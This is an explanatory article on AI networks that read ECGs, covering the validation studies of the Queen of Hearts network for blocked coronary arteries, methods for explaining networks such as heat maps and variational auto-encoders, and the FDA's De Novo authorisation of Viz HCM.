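Queen of Hearts is a network from Powerful Medical, whose other network outperformed 12SL. It is designed to detect occlusion myocardial infarction (OMI), a heart attack in which an artery is blocked or so narrowed that it needs opening urgently, whatever the ST segment looks like.

Herman and colleagues trained the network on 18,616 ECGs from 10,543 patients with suspected heart attacks, most of them from the heart centre in Aalst. Part of the labelling came from angiograms. The rest came from ECG readings by Stephen Smith and Pendell Meyers, two doctors with a special interest in the ECG signs of blocked arteries.

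The model has about 210,000 weights, compared with more than ten million in the Stanford rhythm network. It takes 2.5 seconds of each lead as input, extracts features from each lead separately, and then combines them. The software can convert a picture of a paper ECG into a waveform, so it doesn't depend on one manufacturer's machine.

The network outputs a score from 0 to 1, and the team had to pick a cut-off. Accuracy is a poor guide when most patients have no blockage, because a network that never raised an alarm would still be right most of the time. They chose the cut-off with the highest Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses true and false positives (TP, FP) and true and false negatives (TN, FN):

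MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN))

It is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for one no better than chance. On the test patients the network scored 0.735.

### The international validation

The test covered 2,263 episodes of suspected heart attack in Belgium and at two American hospitals, and 489 of them were OMI. Doctors applied the millimetre rule to the same ECGs, and Smith and Meyers read them without seeing any clinical information.

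| Method | OMI found (of 489) | False alarms (of 1,774) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millimetre rule | 159 | 41 | 32.5% | 97.7% |
| Network, usual cut-off | 394 | 111 | 80.6% | 93.7% |
| Network, stricter cut-off | 322 | 45 | 65.8% | 97.5% |
| Smith and Meyers | 357 | 77 | 73.0% | 95.7% |

The stricter cut-off gives the fairest comparison because the network's specificity there matches the rule's. At that cut-off, the network detected twice as many blocked arteries with almost the same number of false alarms.

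Of the 330 blockages that the rule missed, 218 were not reopened within two hours. The network recognised 133 of those 218 on the first ECG, which could have made a large difference to those patients, who waited a median of 9.3 hours. Herman and colleagues report that the network reached the diagnosis three hours sooner than the rule on average. That figure is harder to interpret because, when a method never spotted the blockage, they counted the time until the angiogram.

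The network's match with Smith and Meyers is less impressive because the two experts had also labelled training ECGs. It shows that the network learned their skill, which is useful because few emergency departments have such experts on duty. It doesn't show how the network compares with other specialists.

The results also depend on the definition of OMI, which included arteries that still had some flow if doctors had opened them urgently, and those doctors had seen the ECG. Counting only arteries with little or no flow raised the network's sensitivity to 87.5% but cut its PPV from 78% to 49%. Its sensitivity was only 57.9% on ECGs with wide QRS complexes.

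The study also does not show whether a network beats engineered features in general, because the millimetre rule is a single feature with a cut-off. Herman and colleagues mention an earlier model that used 73 hand-picked ECG features and also outperformed the standard criteria, but they did not run it on their patients.

Powerful Medical has extensive ties to the study. Herman co-founded the company and is its chief medical officer, and several other authors worked there. The company's *Detect Acute Heart Attacks with Queen of Hearts™ AI ECG* lists Jozef Bartunek, one of the senior cardiologists on the paper, as a co-founder. Cardiovascular Business' *FDA sees promise in new AI model for heart attack detection* credits Smith with training the model, and Powerful Medical quotes him in its marketing.

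### Patients who had already set off the alarm

The best-publicised result since then comes from a registry of 1,032 emergency activations at three hospitals between 2020 and 2024. *AI ECG Better Detects Severe Heart Attacks in Emergency Setting* (2025), an announcement from the American College of Cardiology, reports that 601 patients had a confirmed STEMI. From the first ECG, the network identified 553 of them (92%) and standard triage identified 427 (71%). The false-positive rate was 7.9% for the network and 41.8% for standard triage.

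The 41.8% is 431 false alarms out of 1,032 activations. If the 7.9% is also out of 1,032, the network raised about 82 false alarms and correctly ruled out STEMI in about 81% of the patients who didn't have it.

This measure put triage at a disadvantage, because the registry contains only people for whom someone had already called the team. All 431 therefore counted as triage errors, while the network could reclassify them. The data left out patients whom triage had sent elsewhere but the network might have flagged. Herman was again the lead author, though the announcement identifies him only as a researcher at the Aalst hospital. In an accompanying editorial, Mohamad Alkhouli of the Mayo Clinic urged caution, partly because the developers had built the model to detect blocked arteries rather than STEMI.

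Sharkey and colleagues, who again include Herman, Smith and Meyers, give enough detail to work out what would happen if a hospital let the network cancel activations. They studied 2,523 activations at three American centres. The network flagged 93.8% of the 2,076 patients who had a heart attack with a responsible artery, and cleared 79.7% of the 133 who had no heart attack. That 79.7% is the headline specificity, and it excludes another 314 patients who had raised troponin but no responsible artery. The network flagged 61.5% of this group, including 78% of those with takotsubo syndrome, a sudden and usually temporary weakening of the heart.

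If the network had decided when to call the catheterization team, it would have prevented 227 of the 447 angiograms that found no responsible artery. It would also have failed to call the team for 128 patients who did have one, 109 of whom had an emergency procedure to restore blood flow. A cardiologist who reread those 128 ECGs saw a reason to call the team in 81, so a doctor with the final say might have caught most of these cases. Using the network as a second opinion therefore looks safer than letting it overrule the doctor.

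Cooper, Genova and colleagues, who all work at one medical school in Houston, ran the cleanest independent check, *An artificial intelligence model for electrocardiogram detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* (2025). According to Powerful Medical's summary, across 304 consecutive activations the network had a sensitivity of 89.2%, compared with 68.3% for the millimetre rule, and a specificity of 72.9%, compared with 51.7%. The network's advantage held up without its developers, though it would still have raised false alarms in about a quarter of the patients without a blockage.

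### Ordinary chest pain

Most people with chest pain never trigger an activation. *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction* (Lindow, Nyström and colleagues, 2026) tested the network on 24,511 consecutive patients with chest pain at five Swedish emergency departments, of whom 467 (1.9%) had OMI. Herman, Smith and Meyers also co-authored this study, but the Swedish team decided who had OMI before anyone ran the network, and the company processed the ECGs without knowing the outcomes.

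| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen of Hearts | 52% | 99% | 51% |
| Millimetre rule | 23% | 98% | 17% |
| Extended rule | 41% | 95% | 14% |
| Glasgow program's diagnosis | 32% | 98% | 26% |

The network missed nearly half the blocked arteries, a far higher share than in the earlier studies. Ambulance crews in that region bypass the emergency department with patients who have an obvious STEMI, so the easiest cases were missing from the sample. The study also used only the first ECG from each patient. A negative result in this setting can't rule out a blockage.

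Still, the network was better than everything else in the table. Of the 237 patients it falsely flagged, 133 did have a heart attack, but without a blocked artery. The millimetre rule raised roughly 500 false alarms and found fewer than half as many blockages. The rule would probably have done better if doctors had applied it, because here software did so with nobody checking the measurements.

The extended rule adds the mirror-image leads for the back wall and special criteria for thick ventricles, left bundle branch block and pacemakers. It closed more than half of the sensitivity gap between the millimetre rule and the network without any machine learning, but it caused more than a thousand false alarms. The network's advantage is therefore mostly that it can detect subtler signs without flagging everything that resembles them.

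A German study by Macherey-Meyer, Meyers and colleagues reports an accuracy of 97.8% in a chest pain unit. Accuracy is a poor basis for comparing this with the Swedish result, because a program that called every Swedish patient negative would have been 98.1% accurate.

An ECG network is less useful for detecting heart attacks in general than for finding a blocked coronary artery. *External validation of an artificial intelligence–based ECG algorithm* (2026) tested a Korean network on 12,630 emergency patients in two prospective European cohorts. Its AUROC for any heart attack, with or without a blockage, was 0.78 in one cohort and 0.84 in the other.

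### Trials that can show a benefit

None of these studies changed anyone's treatment. The largest trial that does is DIFOCCULT-3, which involves 6,000 patients at 18 Turkish hospitals, according to Powerful Medical. It compares care organised around OMI, with the network's help, against care organised around STEMI, and its main outcome is death within a year. The results so far cover secondary outcomes, and patients in the network's arm had their arteries reopened sooner. In October 2025, Powerful Medical (2025) expected the survival data in 2026, and in November 2026 its website still listed the trial as active.

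Even a clear survival benefit wouldn't show how much the network contributed, because the intervention arm gets both the software and a different way of classifying heart attacks. TITAN OMI, a 500-patient trial that began recruiting in August 2025, tests the narrower question of whether real-time readings from the network speed up diagnosis and treatment in patients without a typical STEMI.

### The critics' own network

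Queen of Hearts already had support among emergency doctors who distrusted the millimetre rule, because some of them had helped to make it. Smith, Meyers and Emre Aslanger, who leads DIFOCCULT-3, co-wrote *From ST-Segment Elevation MI to Occlusion MI* (McLaren, Nunes de Alencar and colleagues, 2024), which argues for classifying heart attacks by whether the artery is blocked. Smith has taught the subtler signs for years on his ECG blog, and he says the model "leverages decades of our ECG morphology research". *A Winning Hand in Cardiology*, a review of the validation on the emergency-medicine blog REBEL EM, calls a sensitive and specific model of this kind an ideal tool for emergency doctors.

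The network's opacity seems to have mattered little to these doctors, probably because it detected something they already believed in and could often see for themselves. They had struggled to get everyone else to see it. Researchers have proposed many ECG criteria for OMI. Herman and colleagues attribute the slow uptake to the criteria's complexity and to doubts about whether two readers would apply them alike, and software removes both difficulties.

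The guidelines have changed less. A 2022 consensus document from the American College of Cardiology acknowledged that sorting patients into STEMI and non-STEMI is an unsatisfactory way to find blocked arteries in time. Yet in August 2026, Lindow and colleagues still described the criteria for emergency treatment as confined to ST elevation. Doctors can order an early angiogram for other reasons, but a positive reading from a network is not a standard one. The same month, the international cardiology societies issued a new definition of a heart attack, which replaces the old numbered types with a classification based on the underlying mechanism, according to ACC's *Global CV Societies Release Updated Universal Definition of MI* (2026). This is closer to how the critics think, but it doesn't settle which patients to send for an emergency angiogram.

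Regulators have gone further than the guideline writers. The product went on sale in Europe in November 2023 (Powerful Medical, *PMcardio Is The First Certified Solution To Outperform Doctors*, 2023) and is certified there as a class IIb (medium to high risk) device. In the United States it was still investigational in August 2026, but in September the FDA authorised it through De Novo, the route for new types of device. Powerful Medical (2026) describes the authorised use as detecting acute heart attacks that require urgent review by a cardiologist, so a positive result is a reason to call the cardiologist, who decides about the angiogram. The company has since agreed with the manufacturer corpuls to build the network into emergency devices that crews use in more than 70 countries.

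## Attempts to explain how the networks reach their answers

When a rule-based program reports a long QT interval, it can print the measurement it used, such as 500 ms against a limit of 450 ms. A cardiologist who doubts the result can check where the T wave ends. A network trained on raw voltages outputs only a probability. Anyone with the software can inspect its weights and every intermediate sum, but none of those numbers is a clinical measurement such as a PR interval or QRS width.

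*Signal or noise?* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale from 0 to 5 for how much a system explains. A level 0 system gives only its answer, such as "Atrial fibrillation: 97%". Level 1 marks the part of the ECG that influenced the answer, level 2 shows how altering the ECG would change the answer, and level 3 names a feature, such as ST elevation in V2. Levels 4 and 5 add the reasoning an expert would give. A rule-based program that prints its measurements is roughly level 3. The usual explanation for a network is a heat map, which is level 1.

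### Heat maps

The simplest heat map, the saliency map, uses the same calculus as training. Gradient descent needs the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight. A saliency map needs the derivative of the network's score with respect to each voltage sample:

Sᵢ = |∂f(x)/∂xᵢ|

Here x is the ECG, xᵢ is one of its samples and f(x) is the score for a diagnosis. The software colours the trace by the size of Sᵢ, so the brightest samples are those where a small change in voltage would change the score most.

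This can go wrong when a feature is already obvious. Suppose that a made-up network's AF score depends only on the height P of the P wave in millivolts:

f(P) = −40 × min(P, 0.1)

Suppose a network's score for atrial fibrillation (AF) depends only on the height of the P wave. The score falls as the P wave grows, because a clear P wave is evidence against AF, but it stops falling at 0.1 mV. If a patient's P wave is 0.2 mV high, making it slightly taller doesn't change the score, so the derivative is 0. A saliency map based on that derivative leaves the P wave blank, although the network used nothing else.

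Integrated gradients avoid this by starting from a baseline, usually a flat line, and adding up the derivatives while the flat line grows into the real ECG:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

Here b is the baseline, and α runs from 0 (the flat line) to 1 (the real ECG). In the example, the derivative is −40 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, an average of −20. The P wave's relevance is therefore 0.2 × (−20) = −4, which equals f(0.2) − f(0). For the usual kinds of network, the relevance scores of all the samples add up to the score for the ECG minus the score for the baseline. Positive relevance counts towards the diagnosis and negative relevance against it.

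Bender, Beinecke and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of a Deep Learning Model for 12-Lead ECG Classification*, applied integrated gradients to the Brazilian network of Ribeiro and colleagues. They approximated the integral in 64 steps and computed a relevance score for each of the 4,096 samples in each of the 12 leads. Most earlier papers had shown a few example maps, which the team considered anecdotal, so they averaged the maps over 200 recordings with AF, 200 with left bundle branch block and 200 normal ones, all from Chinese hospitals. They repeated the analysis on a German archive.

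Atrial fibrillation (AF) and left bundle branch block both have textbook criteria to compare the maps with. For AF, the scores for abnormal and normal recordings differed most in lead V1, where the ripples from the quivering atria usually show best. In normal recordings, the P waves counted strongly against AF. For left bundle branch block, the widened QRS counted towards the diagnosis, and a T wave pointing the same way as the QRS counted against it. The German ECGs, which were recorded on other machines and mostly in the early 1990s, gave similar results.

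The results only partly matched the textbook. Patients with left bundle branch block lack Q waves in the leads facing the left side of the heart, and the network may not have learned this. For AF, the positive relevance fell mostly on the R peaks, although a QRS complex looks much the same with or without AF. Bender and colleagues assume that the network responded to the irregular spacing of the peaks, but acknowledge that the method can't separate the spacing from the shape.

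The maps were more informative about mistakes. In several recordings where the network missed AF, the relevance was concentrated on noise or baseline drift. The network had given one of these recordings an AF probability of 0.008. In another recording the network was right, with a probability of about 0.90, but the relevance again lay mainly on an artefact. A developer could use such maps to find out what kind of noise causes a network's errors.

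### Predicting the network's answer from engineered features

A different approach leaves the inside of the network alone and tests how well ordinary measurements predict its answers. Attia, Lerman and Friedman (2021), in *Deep neural networks learn by using human-selected electrocardiogram features and novel features*, did this with two Mayo Clinic networks, one that estimates a patient's age from an ECG and one that estimates sex. They took 100,000 ECGs with 245 measurements each, which GE's software had made from the averaged beat. On half of the ECGs they trained a "student" model to predict the network's output, and on the other half they tested it. The simplest student was a weighted sum:

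ŷ = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₂₄₅z₂₄₅ + b

The z values are the measurements, and ŷ is the student's guess at what the network will answer. The student's target is the network's answer, even where that answer is wrong. The score is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the network's output and ȳ its average. Suppose the age network gives four patients' ECGs ages of 40, 50, 60 and 70, and the student guesses 45, 50, 60 and 65. The squared errors add up to 50 and the squared distances from the average of 55 add up to 500, so R² is 0.9. The student has then accounted for 90% of the variation in the network's answers.

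The real students did less well. The weighted sum reached an R² of 0.57 for age and 0.49 for sex, while a small neural network using the same 245 measurements reached 0.70 and 0.69. The gap suggests that the big networks work partly by combining familiar measurements in complicated ways. But the small network is also hard to interpret. Its 0.70 shows how much of the answer the measurements contain, but a doctor still can't see how to get from the measurements to the answer.

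The team also tried to recover each measurement from the 640 numbers that the networks compute just before their final layers. A weighted sum of those numbers recovered the average time between beats in the age network with an R² of 0.84, and the height of the tallest R wave in the sex network with 0.86. The PR interval was much harder to recover (0.43 and 0.37), and so was the duration of the T wave (about 0.25 in both).

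Heart rate had almost no relation to age in these patients (R² below 0.001), yet the age network still encoded it. Attia and colleagues take this as a sign that some features are natural to ECGs whatever the task. They may be right, but the result also means that finding a measurement inside a network doesn't prove that the measurement has much effect on the answer.

About 30% of the variation remained unexplained, and the paper gives three possible reasons. The networks may have found real features that experts never named, the experts' definitions may be too vague to capture what the networks measure precisely, or the networks may have learned false associations that happened to hold in the training data. Some of the remainder could also be ordinary variation between beats, because the networks received the whole ten seconds while the measurements came from one averaged beat. The study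 can't distinguish between these explanations, so its conclusion that novel features help the networks perform better is plausible but goes beyond the evidence.

### Networks built around a few readable factors

A team at the University Medical Center Utrecht argued that researchers should stop explaining opaque networks afterwards and build readable ones instead. Van de Leur, Bos and colleagues (2022), in *Inherently explainable deep neural network-based interpretation of electrocardiograms using variational auto-encoders*, trained a network on 1,144,331 averaged beats from 251,473 patients, without any diagnoses. One half of the network, the encoder, squeezes each beat into 32 numbers, or factors. The other half, the decoder, redraws the beat from those factors alone. Training minimises

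loss = reconstruction error + β × Σⱼ ½(μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − ln σⱼ²)

For each factor j, the encoder outputs a mean μⱼ and a spread σⱼ instead of a single value. The second term is a penalty for using the factor. A factor that always has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1 carries no information about the ECG and has no penalty. A factor with a mean of 2 and a spread of 0.5 has a penalty of ½(4 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.39) = 2.32, multiplied by β. The network therefore uses a factor only when it improves the reconstructed ECG by more than the penalty, and a high β pushes the factors to vary independently of one another. In Utrecht, 11 of the 32 factors went unused, leaving 21.

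To find out what a factor means, the researchers set all the factors to zero, which makes the decoder output the average ECG, and then varied one factor from −5 to 5. Factor 10 was almost the same as heart rate (correlation 0.96). Factor 8 follows the PR interval, though less closely (0.62), and factors 1 and 5 raise the ST segment. For ordinary diagnoses, the researchers used the sigmoid to convert a weighted sum of the 21 factors into a probability, as Hughes and colleagues did with their five measurements.

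A patient with sinus tachycardia has a high value of factor 10, which raises the probability of the diagnosis. A doctor can look up the value and its weight, and use the decoder to see how a higher value changes the beat.

Across the common diagnoses, this model had a mean AUROC of 0.94, against 0.96 for an ordinary network and 0.73 for GE's rule-based program. GE's program scored low partly because it gives yes-or-no answers, which produce many ties. The ordinary network was clearly better at detecting thick heart muscle and low QRS voltage, because the decoder doesn't always draw the R wave at the right height. The decoder was least accurate on ECGs that suggested a heart attack or ventricular tachycardia, where its drawings correlated with the originals at only 0.62 to 0.70. Such ECGs are rare, so they contributed little to the training.

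For a low ejection fraction, the 21 factors gave an AUROC of 0.90 and the ordinary network 0.91. For death within a year, they gave 0.76 and 0.75. For both tasks, though, the team replaced the weighted sum with a large set of decision trees, then needed a separate method, SHAP, to estimate how much each factor had contributed. The model is easier to read than a network on raw voltages, but calling it explainable by design overstates how explainable it is on these tasks. The journal version has a more modest title, *Improving explainability of deep neural network-based electrocardiogram interpretation using variational auto-encoders*.

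One practical advantage of the factors is that training a model on 21 numbers takes far fewer patients than training one on raw ECGs. The Utrecht group later applied the factors to 1,306 ECGs from people about to receive a pacemaker that makes both ventricles beat together. According to *Quest for the ideal assessment of electrical ventricular dyssynchrony*, the factors predicted death, a heart pump or a transplant with a c-statistic of 0.69, compared with 0.57 for the guideline criteria.

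Whether readability costs accuracy depends on the comparison. The Utrecht team gave their ordinary network the averaged beat, which leaves out variation from beat to beat. Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models*, also tested a network on the full ten seconds. They trained their encoder on more than three million ECGs from Boston and Brazil, which gave 80 usable factors, and compared six models on the Boston patients:

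| Model | Mean error in age, years | Sex, AUROC | Death within five years, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network on ten seconds | 7.50 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Network on the averaged beat | 7.60 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Network on the beat redrawn from factors | 8.33 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Small network on the 80 factors | 8.38 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Weighted sum of the 80 factors | 10.04 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| SCAN | 10.76 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

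SCAN links the factors and a patient characteristic in both directions, so it can also generate the typical ECG for a given age. These ECGs match cardiologists' knowledge that the PR interval and QRS duration increase with age, while QRS amplitude decreases.

Compressing the beat into factors reduced accuracy slightly, and limiting the model to a plain weighted sum reduced it much more. The weighted sum's error in predicting age was ten years, close to the 10.6 that Zvuloni and colleagues got from engineered features, though on different patients. The results of the Utrecht team and of Patlatzoglou and colleagues conflict less than their conclusions do. The Utrecht team lost almost no accuracy on ordinary diagnoses, while Patlatzoglou and colleagues lost a good deal on age, sex and death. Engineered features had followed a similar pattern, keeping up with a network on diagnosis but falling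 behind it on age.

Another line of work keeps the opaque network and generates altered ECGs to test it. *Generative counterfactual framework for explainable artificial intelligence-ECG predictions* (2026) describes "what-if" waveforms that show how a change in shape or rhythm would change the output. This would reach level 2 on the scale, but the answers can be no more reliable than the model that generates the altered ECGs.

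### Unstable maps

The most thorough test of heat maps is the 2026 study by Arends and colleagues that proposed the scale. Van de Leur and others who built the 21-factor model were co-authors, so they had some interest in the maps doing badly, but the design looks fair. The team used 873,710 ECGs and trained ten networks for each of nine findings, including AF, first-degree block and a normal rhythm. The networks in each group of ten differed only in their random starting weights, and each group had a mean AUROC above 0.95. They then applied 12 heat-map methods to all 90 networks.

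Ten networks with the same training and nearly the same accuracy produced maps of the same ECG with an average correlation of only 0.52, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. Even for a normal rhythm, the correlation was only 0.57. It depended heavily on the method used to make the maps, and was 0.82 for SmoothGrad, which averages the saliency maps of many slightly noisy copies of an ECG, but 0.29 for Guided GradCAM. Different methods applied to the same network often produced maps with little in common. Bender and colleagues had also seen their methods disagree, and preferred integrated gradients because its maps were the most distinct, a choice based more on convenience than on accuracy.

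A low correlation between networks doesn't prove that the maps are wrong, because two networks can reach the same answer in different ways and each map may describe its own network correctly. But in that case, one network's map is a poor guide to how the disease changes the ECG, which is what researchers often use the maps to study.

In one of two further experiments on the maps, the researchers replaced the weights of an AF network with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroys everything it has learned. Maps from most methods, including integrated gradients, lost all resemblance to the originals. Maps from Saliency, SmoothGrad and a method called Guided Backpropagation kept some resemblance, so part of what they show comes from the shape of the ECG and would appear whatever the network had learned.

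In the other experiment, the team altered the 30% of data points that each method had ranked as most important, which should make the network fail if the ranking is right. With SmoothGrad's ranking, the AUROC fell to about 0.50, no better than guessing. With GradCAM's, it was still 0.92, so the highlighted points had hardly mattered. SmoothGrad did best at finding the points that matter but also failed the random-weights test, so it is hard to recommend any method without reservation.

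*Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias* warns that harmless baseline noise or a small movement of a lead can also drastically shift the area a map highlights, while the network and its prediction stay the same.

Even a stable and accurate heat map shows only which parts of the ECG influenced the network's answer. If it highlights the T wave, the reason could be the wave's height, its shape or the length of the QT interval. Maps for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle, concentrate on the ST segment and T wave, according to *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*. A cardiologist could suspect several abnormalities there. Van de Leur and colleagues point out that this ambiguity invites confirmation bias, because readers assume that the network used the feature they consider important. Heat maps also give each point its own score, whereas doctors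 often judge features together. For example, raised ST segments in V2 and V3 become worrying when other leads show the mirror image.

### Cues from the hospital, the machine and the patient

The best argument for looking inside a network is that it may be right for a bad reason, and the 21 factors provided a possible example. Van de Leur and colleagues found that a low ejection fraction was predicted by expected signs, such as a fast heart rate and inverted T waves, but also by ST elevation. Their explanation is that the model was partly detecting heart attacks in progress, which weaken the heart. Patients having heart attacks are common in large hospitals but would be rare in a screening programme for people who feel well. The AUROC of 0.90 did not reveal this problem because the test patients came from the same hospital. The team suggests that the same cue may explain why the Mayo network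 did worse in a population study, but they did not test that.

A network can also pick up cues from the ECG machine. Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses one filter setting and its outpatient clinic another. Emergency patients are sicker, so the filter setting alone would help predict disease at that hospital, but not at the next one. A heat map would be a poor way to detect this, because a filter changes the whole trace rather than one part of it. Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz list filters, sampling rates and lead placement among the reasons networks perform worse when they are used elsewhere.

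Patlatzoglou and colleagues found indirect evidence that networks use details no reader would look at. Their redrawn beats had an average error of only 0.006 mV, yet a network trained on original beats did about 9% worse on the redrawn ones. A network trained on redrawn beats did equally well on both. The original network must have relied on something that the redrawing removed. That could be a real sign of disease, or it could be pacemaker spikes or electrical noise from tense muscles, which may accompany illness in one set of patients but not in another.

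A network could also use the patient's age and sex as cues. Since a network can estimate age to within eight years and sex with an AUROC of 0.94, one trained to detect a disease can probably pick up both. Using them isn't necessarily a fault, because age is a risk factor for most heart disease. It is a fault when a network gives older people a high score because they are old and misses the disease in the young. The commercial version of Mayo's network missed more cases in patients under 40 and raised more false alarms in those over 80, which is consistent with this problem, though the study did not establish the cause.

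Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz report documented differences in model performance by sex, age, race, ethnicity and income, and attribute them to training data in which some groups are scarce. Few studies are set up to find such differences. *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence and Electrocardiography for Cardiovascular Disease Diagnosis* found that only 29% of ECG datasets reported patients' race, and nobody can check for racial differences without that information. *Addressing Explainability, Transparency and Interpretability Requirements of AI Models for ECG Analysis* found that 12% of papers on explainable ECG models tested for fairness across ethnic groups.

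*Artificial intelligence electrocardiography for left ventricular systolic dysfunction* reports that a foundation model trained to detect weak pumping kept its performance when the demographic mix of the training data was unbalanced. That is encouraging, but it concerns one condition, and the model had an unusually large amount of pretraining, on 983,200 ECGs. A smaller network might behave differently.

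### Reassurance and safety

Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz write that clinicians often regard heat maps as "post hoc reassurance". Usability studies suggest that doctors find the maps somewhat helpful and feel more confident, but rarely manage the patient differently. Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz also cite a systematic review of 45 studies, which found the field fragmented and its methods not validated well enough for deployment, with open questions about their stability, computing demands and readiness for regulators.

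Few teams have tested explanations on the people who would use them. In one study that Arends and colleagues cite, clinicians gave saliency maps for finding blocked arteries on ambulance ECGs an average rating of 0.66 on a scale from −3 to +3. Across cardiac AI, *A Review of Evaluation Approaches for Explainable AI With Applications in Cardiology* found that 43% of studies had not assessed their explanations and that 11% had clinicians assess them.

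Trials with rule-based programs showed that doctors tend to accept a wrong computer reading, and critics worry that a persuasive map may make this worse. The review of children's arrhythmias warns that clinicians may accept a wrong classification simply because an appealing graphic comes with it. The maps are also least useful for the diagnoses doctors most need help with, such as a low ejection fraction, where a cardiologist can't tell a good map from a bad one. For AF, a map repeats what a cardiologist can already see. These critics think money and effort should go into testing whether the answers are right. Patlatzoglou and colleagues lean that way, concluding that if explainability always handicaps a model, perhaps researchers should argue for rigorous validation instead, at least where accuracy matters most.

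One argument for explanations is that a doctor never acts on the ECG alone. *Artificial Intelligence and ECG* argues that clinicians need to understand how a system reached its decision in order to combine it with the rest of their assessment. Suppose a network flags a weak heart mainly because the pulse is fast, and the patient has a high fever. A doctor who knew the reason could discount the alert and repeat the ECG the next day, but a probability alone would give no basis for doing so. This is a good argument for explanations that name a feature, but a heat map over the QRS complexes would not show that the heart rate was the reason.

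Explanations can also partly make up for a limit of validation, which only shows how well a network works where someone has tested it. Hughes and colleagues saw their network fail in the UK Biobank but could not work out why, whereas the Utrecht team found a suspect cue within their own hospital. Developers seem better placed to use such a finding than a doctor with one patient, because they can examine thousands of ECGs and retrain the model. There is some evidence, though not much, that explanations help in auditing networks, and the evidence that they help at the bedside is weaker.

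European law may require some explanation in any case. *Deep learning for electrocardiogram interpretation* notes that several articles of the EU's data protection regulation support a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, and that the EU's AI Act adds obligations for high-risk systems. It also notes that the rules do not specify how much explanation a system must give. Under a lenient reading, a heat map might be enough, even if the method that made it produces similar maps after everything the network has learned is erased.

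## Approving and paying for a network that detects thickened heart muscle

In the United States, a company can sell an ECG network without explaining how the network reaches its answers. The FDA set the terms for such sales in August 2023, when it authorised Viz HCM, software from Viz.ai that looks for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (HCM), an inherited thickening of the heart muscle. About one person in 500 has HCM. Many feel well for years, but the thick muscle can obstruct blood flow, and the disease can cause sudden death, including in young athletes.

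The ECG of someone with HCM is usually abnormal but rarely conclusive. Cleveland Clinic's *AI-Enhanced ECG Analysis Shows Strong Accuracy in Detecting Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy* reports that more than 90% of patients have an abnormal tracing, most often with signs of thick muscle, Q waves or changes in the heart's electrical recovery. All of these also occur in other diseases. The article also reports that nearly 85% of cases are undiagnosed, underdiagnosed or misdiagnosed.

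Viz HCM analyses 12-lead ECGs recorded during routine care. If it finds signs of HCM, it sends a notification to a mobile app, where a clinician can open the tracing. The clinician then checks the patient's records and decides whether to order a heart scan.

### De Novo and 510(k)

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. A new kind of device starts in class III, the strictest, whatever its actual risk, and normally needs premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. If the device's risk is low or moderate, the company can instead file a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to move the device into class I or II. For class II, the FDA writes "special controls", requirements that apply to that device and every later one of the same type.

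The FDA received Viz.ai's request on January 10, 2023. It granted the request that August and created a class II device type called cardiovascular machine learning-based notification software.

Later companies can use the quicker 510(k) route, which requires them to show that their device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness.

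The FDA received Anumana's application for its low ejection fraction network on September 5, 2023, soon after authorizing Viz HCM, and cleared the network 23 days later with Viz HCM as the predicate (FDA, 2023). The two products detect different diseases, and Anumana had trained its network separately on Mayo Clinic patients. The FDA considered them equivalent largely because both analyze a 12-lead ECG and prompt a doctor to investigate further.

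### What the special controls require

FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM* lists the special controls. A company must test its software on real-world data from at least three geographically diverse sites that supplied no training data. The test set needs enough patients from each important group, such as patients of different ages or those recorded on different ECG machines, to estimate the software's performance in each. The company must also justify its performance targets in light of the risks of follow-up tests, and study whether users are likely to misread the output.

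None of the controls requires the software to explain a particular result. The closest requirements are a general description of the model, including its inputs and outputs, and guidance for users on interpreting results. A company can meet both without showing which part of an ECG led to a positive result. The FDA did not include opacity among the four health risks it listed, which were wrong results, bias or poor generalisation, use on unsupported patients or machines, and overreliance on the output.

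The FDA restricted how doctors may use the network's output. It defines the device type as software "not intended to provide diagnostic quality output". The label must warn users not to skip follow-up just because the software raised no flag. It must also state that the output can't replace a full evaluation and may not be enough on its own to justify further tests.

This arrangement relies on the scan instead of an explanation, which again leaves out patients the software doesn't flag. They should get the same care as before the hospital bought the software, but that assumes a busy doctor who knows the software found nothing will consider HCM as often as before. Trials with rule-based programs give some reason to doubt that.

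The FDA's reasoning about missed cases is hard to follow. It calls them the primary risk, then says the test's high specificity is enough to address that risk. But specificity doesn't measure how many sick people a test misses. The protection against missed cases comes from the warning on the label.

The evidence on overreliance was also thin. Viz.ai watched 16 cardiologists work through two scenarios. None made an error, all understood that the flag was not a diagnosis, and 15 acknowledged the flag. The FDA accepted a test with only cardiologists because it reasoned that other doctors would probably refer patients more readily than cardiologists would.

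The special controls don't limit the software to a yes-or-no result. The FDA's *Product Classification* entry for a later device of this type, which detects cardiac amyloidosis (deposits of abnormal protein that stiffen the heart), allows it to report the disease's "presence, absence, or likelihood". So the fixed cut-off in Anumana's software, which users can't adjust, comes from how the company designed the product it submitted. The FDA also cleared Viz HCM and most of its successors as yes-or-no devices.

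### One test, three prevalences

Viz.ai trained its network on 831,329 ECGs from 301,106 patients, of whom about 1.5% had HCM. It tested the network on 3,196 ECGs from three other hospitals, 291 of them from patients with HCM. The network flagged 199 of the 291, a sensitivity of 68.4%. Among the 2,905 patients without HCM, it raised 25 false alarms, a specificity of 99.1%.

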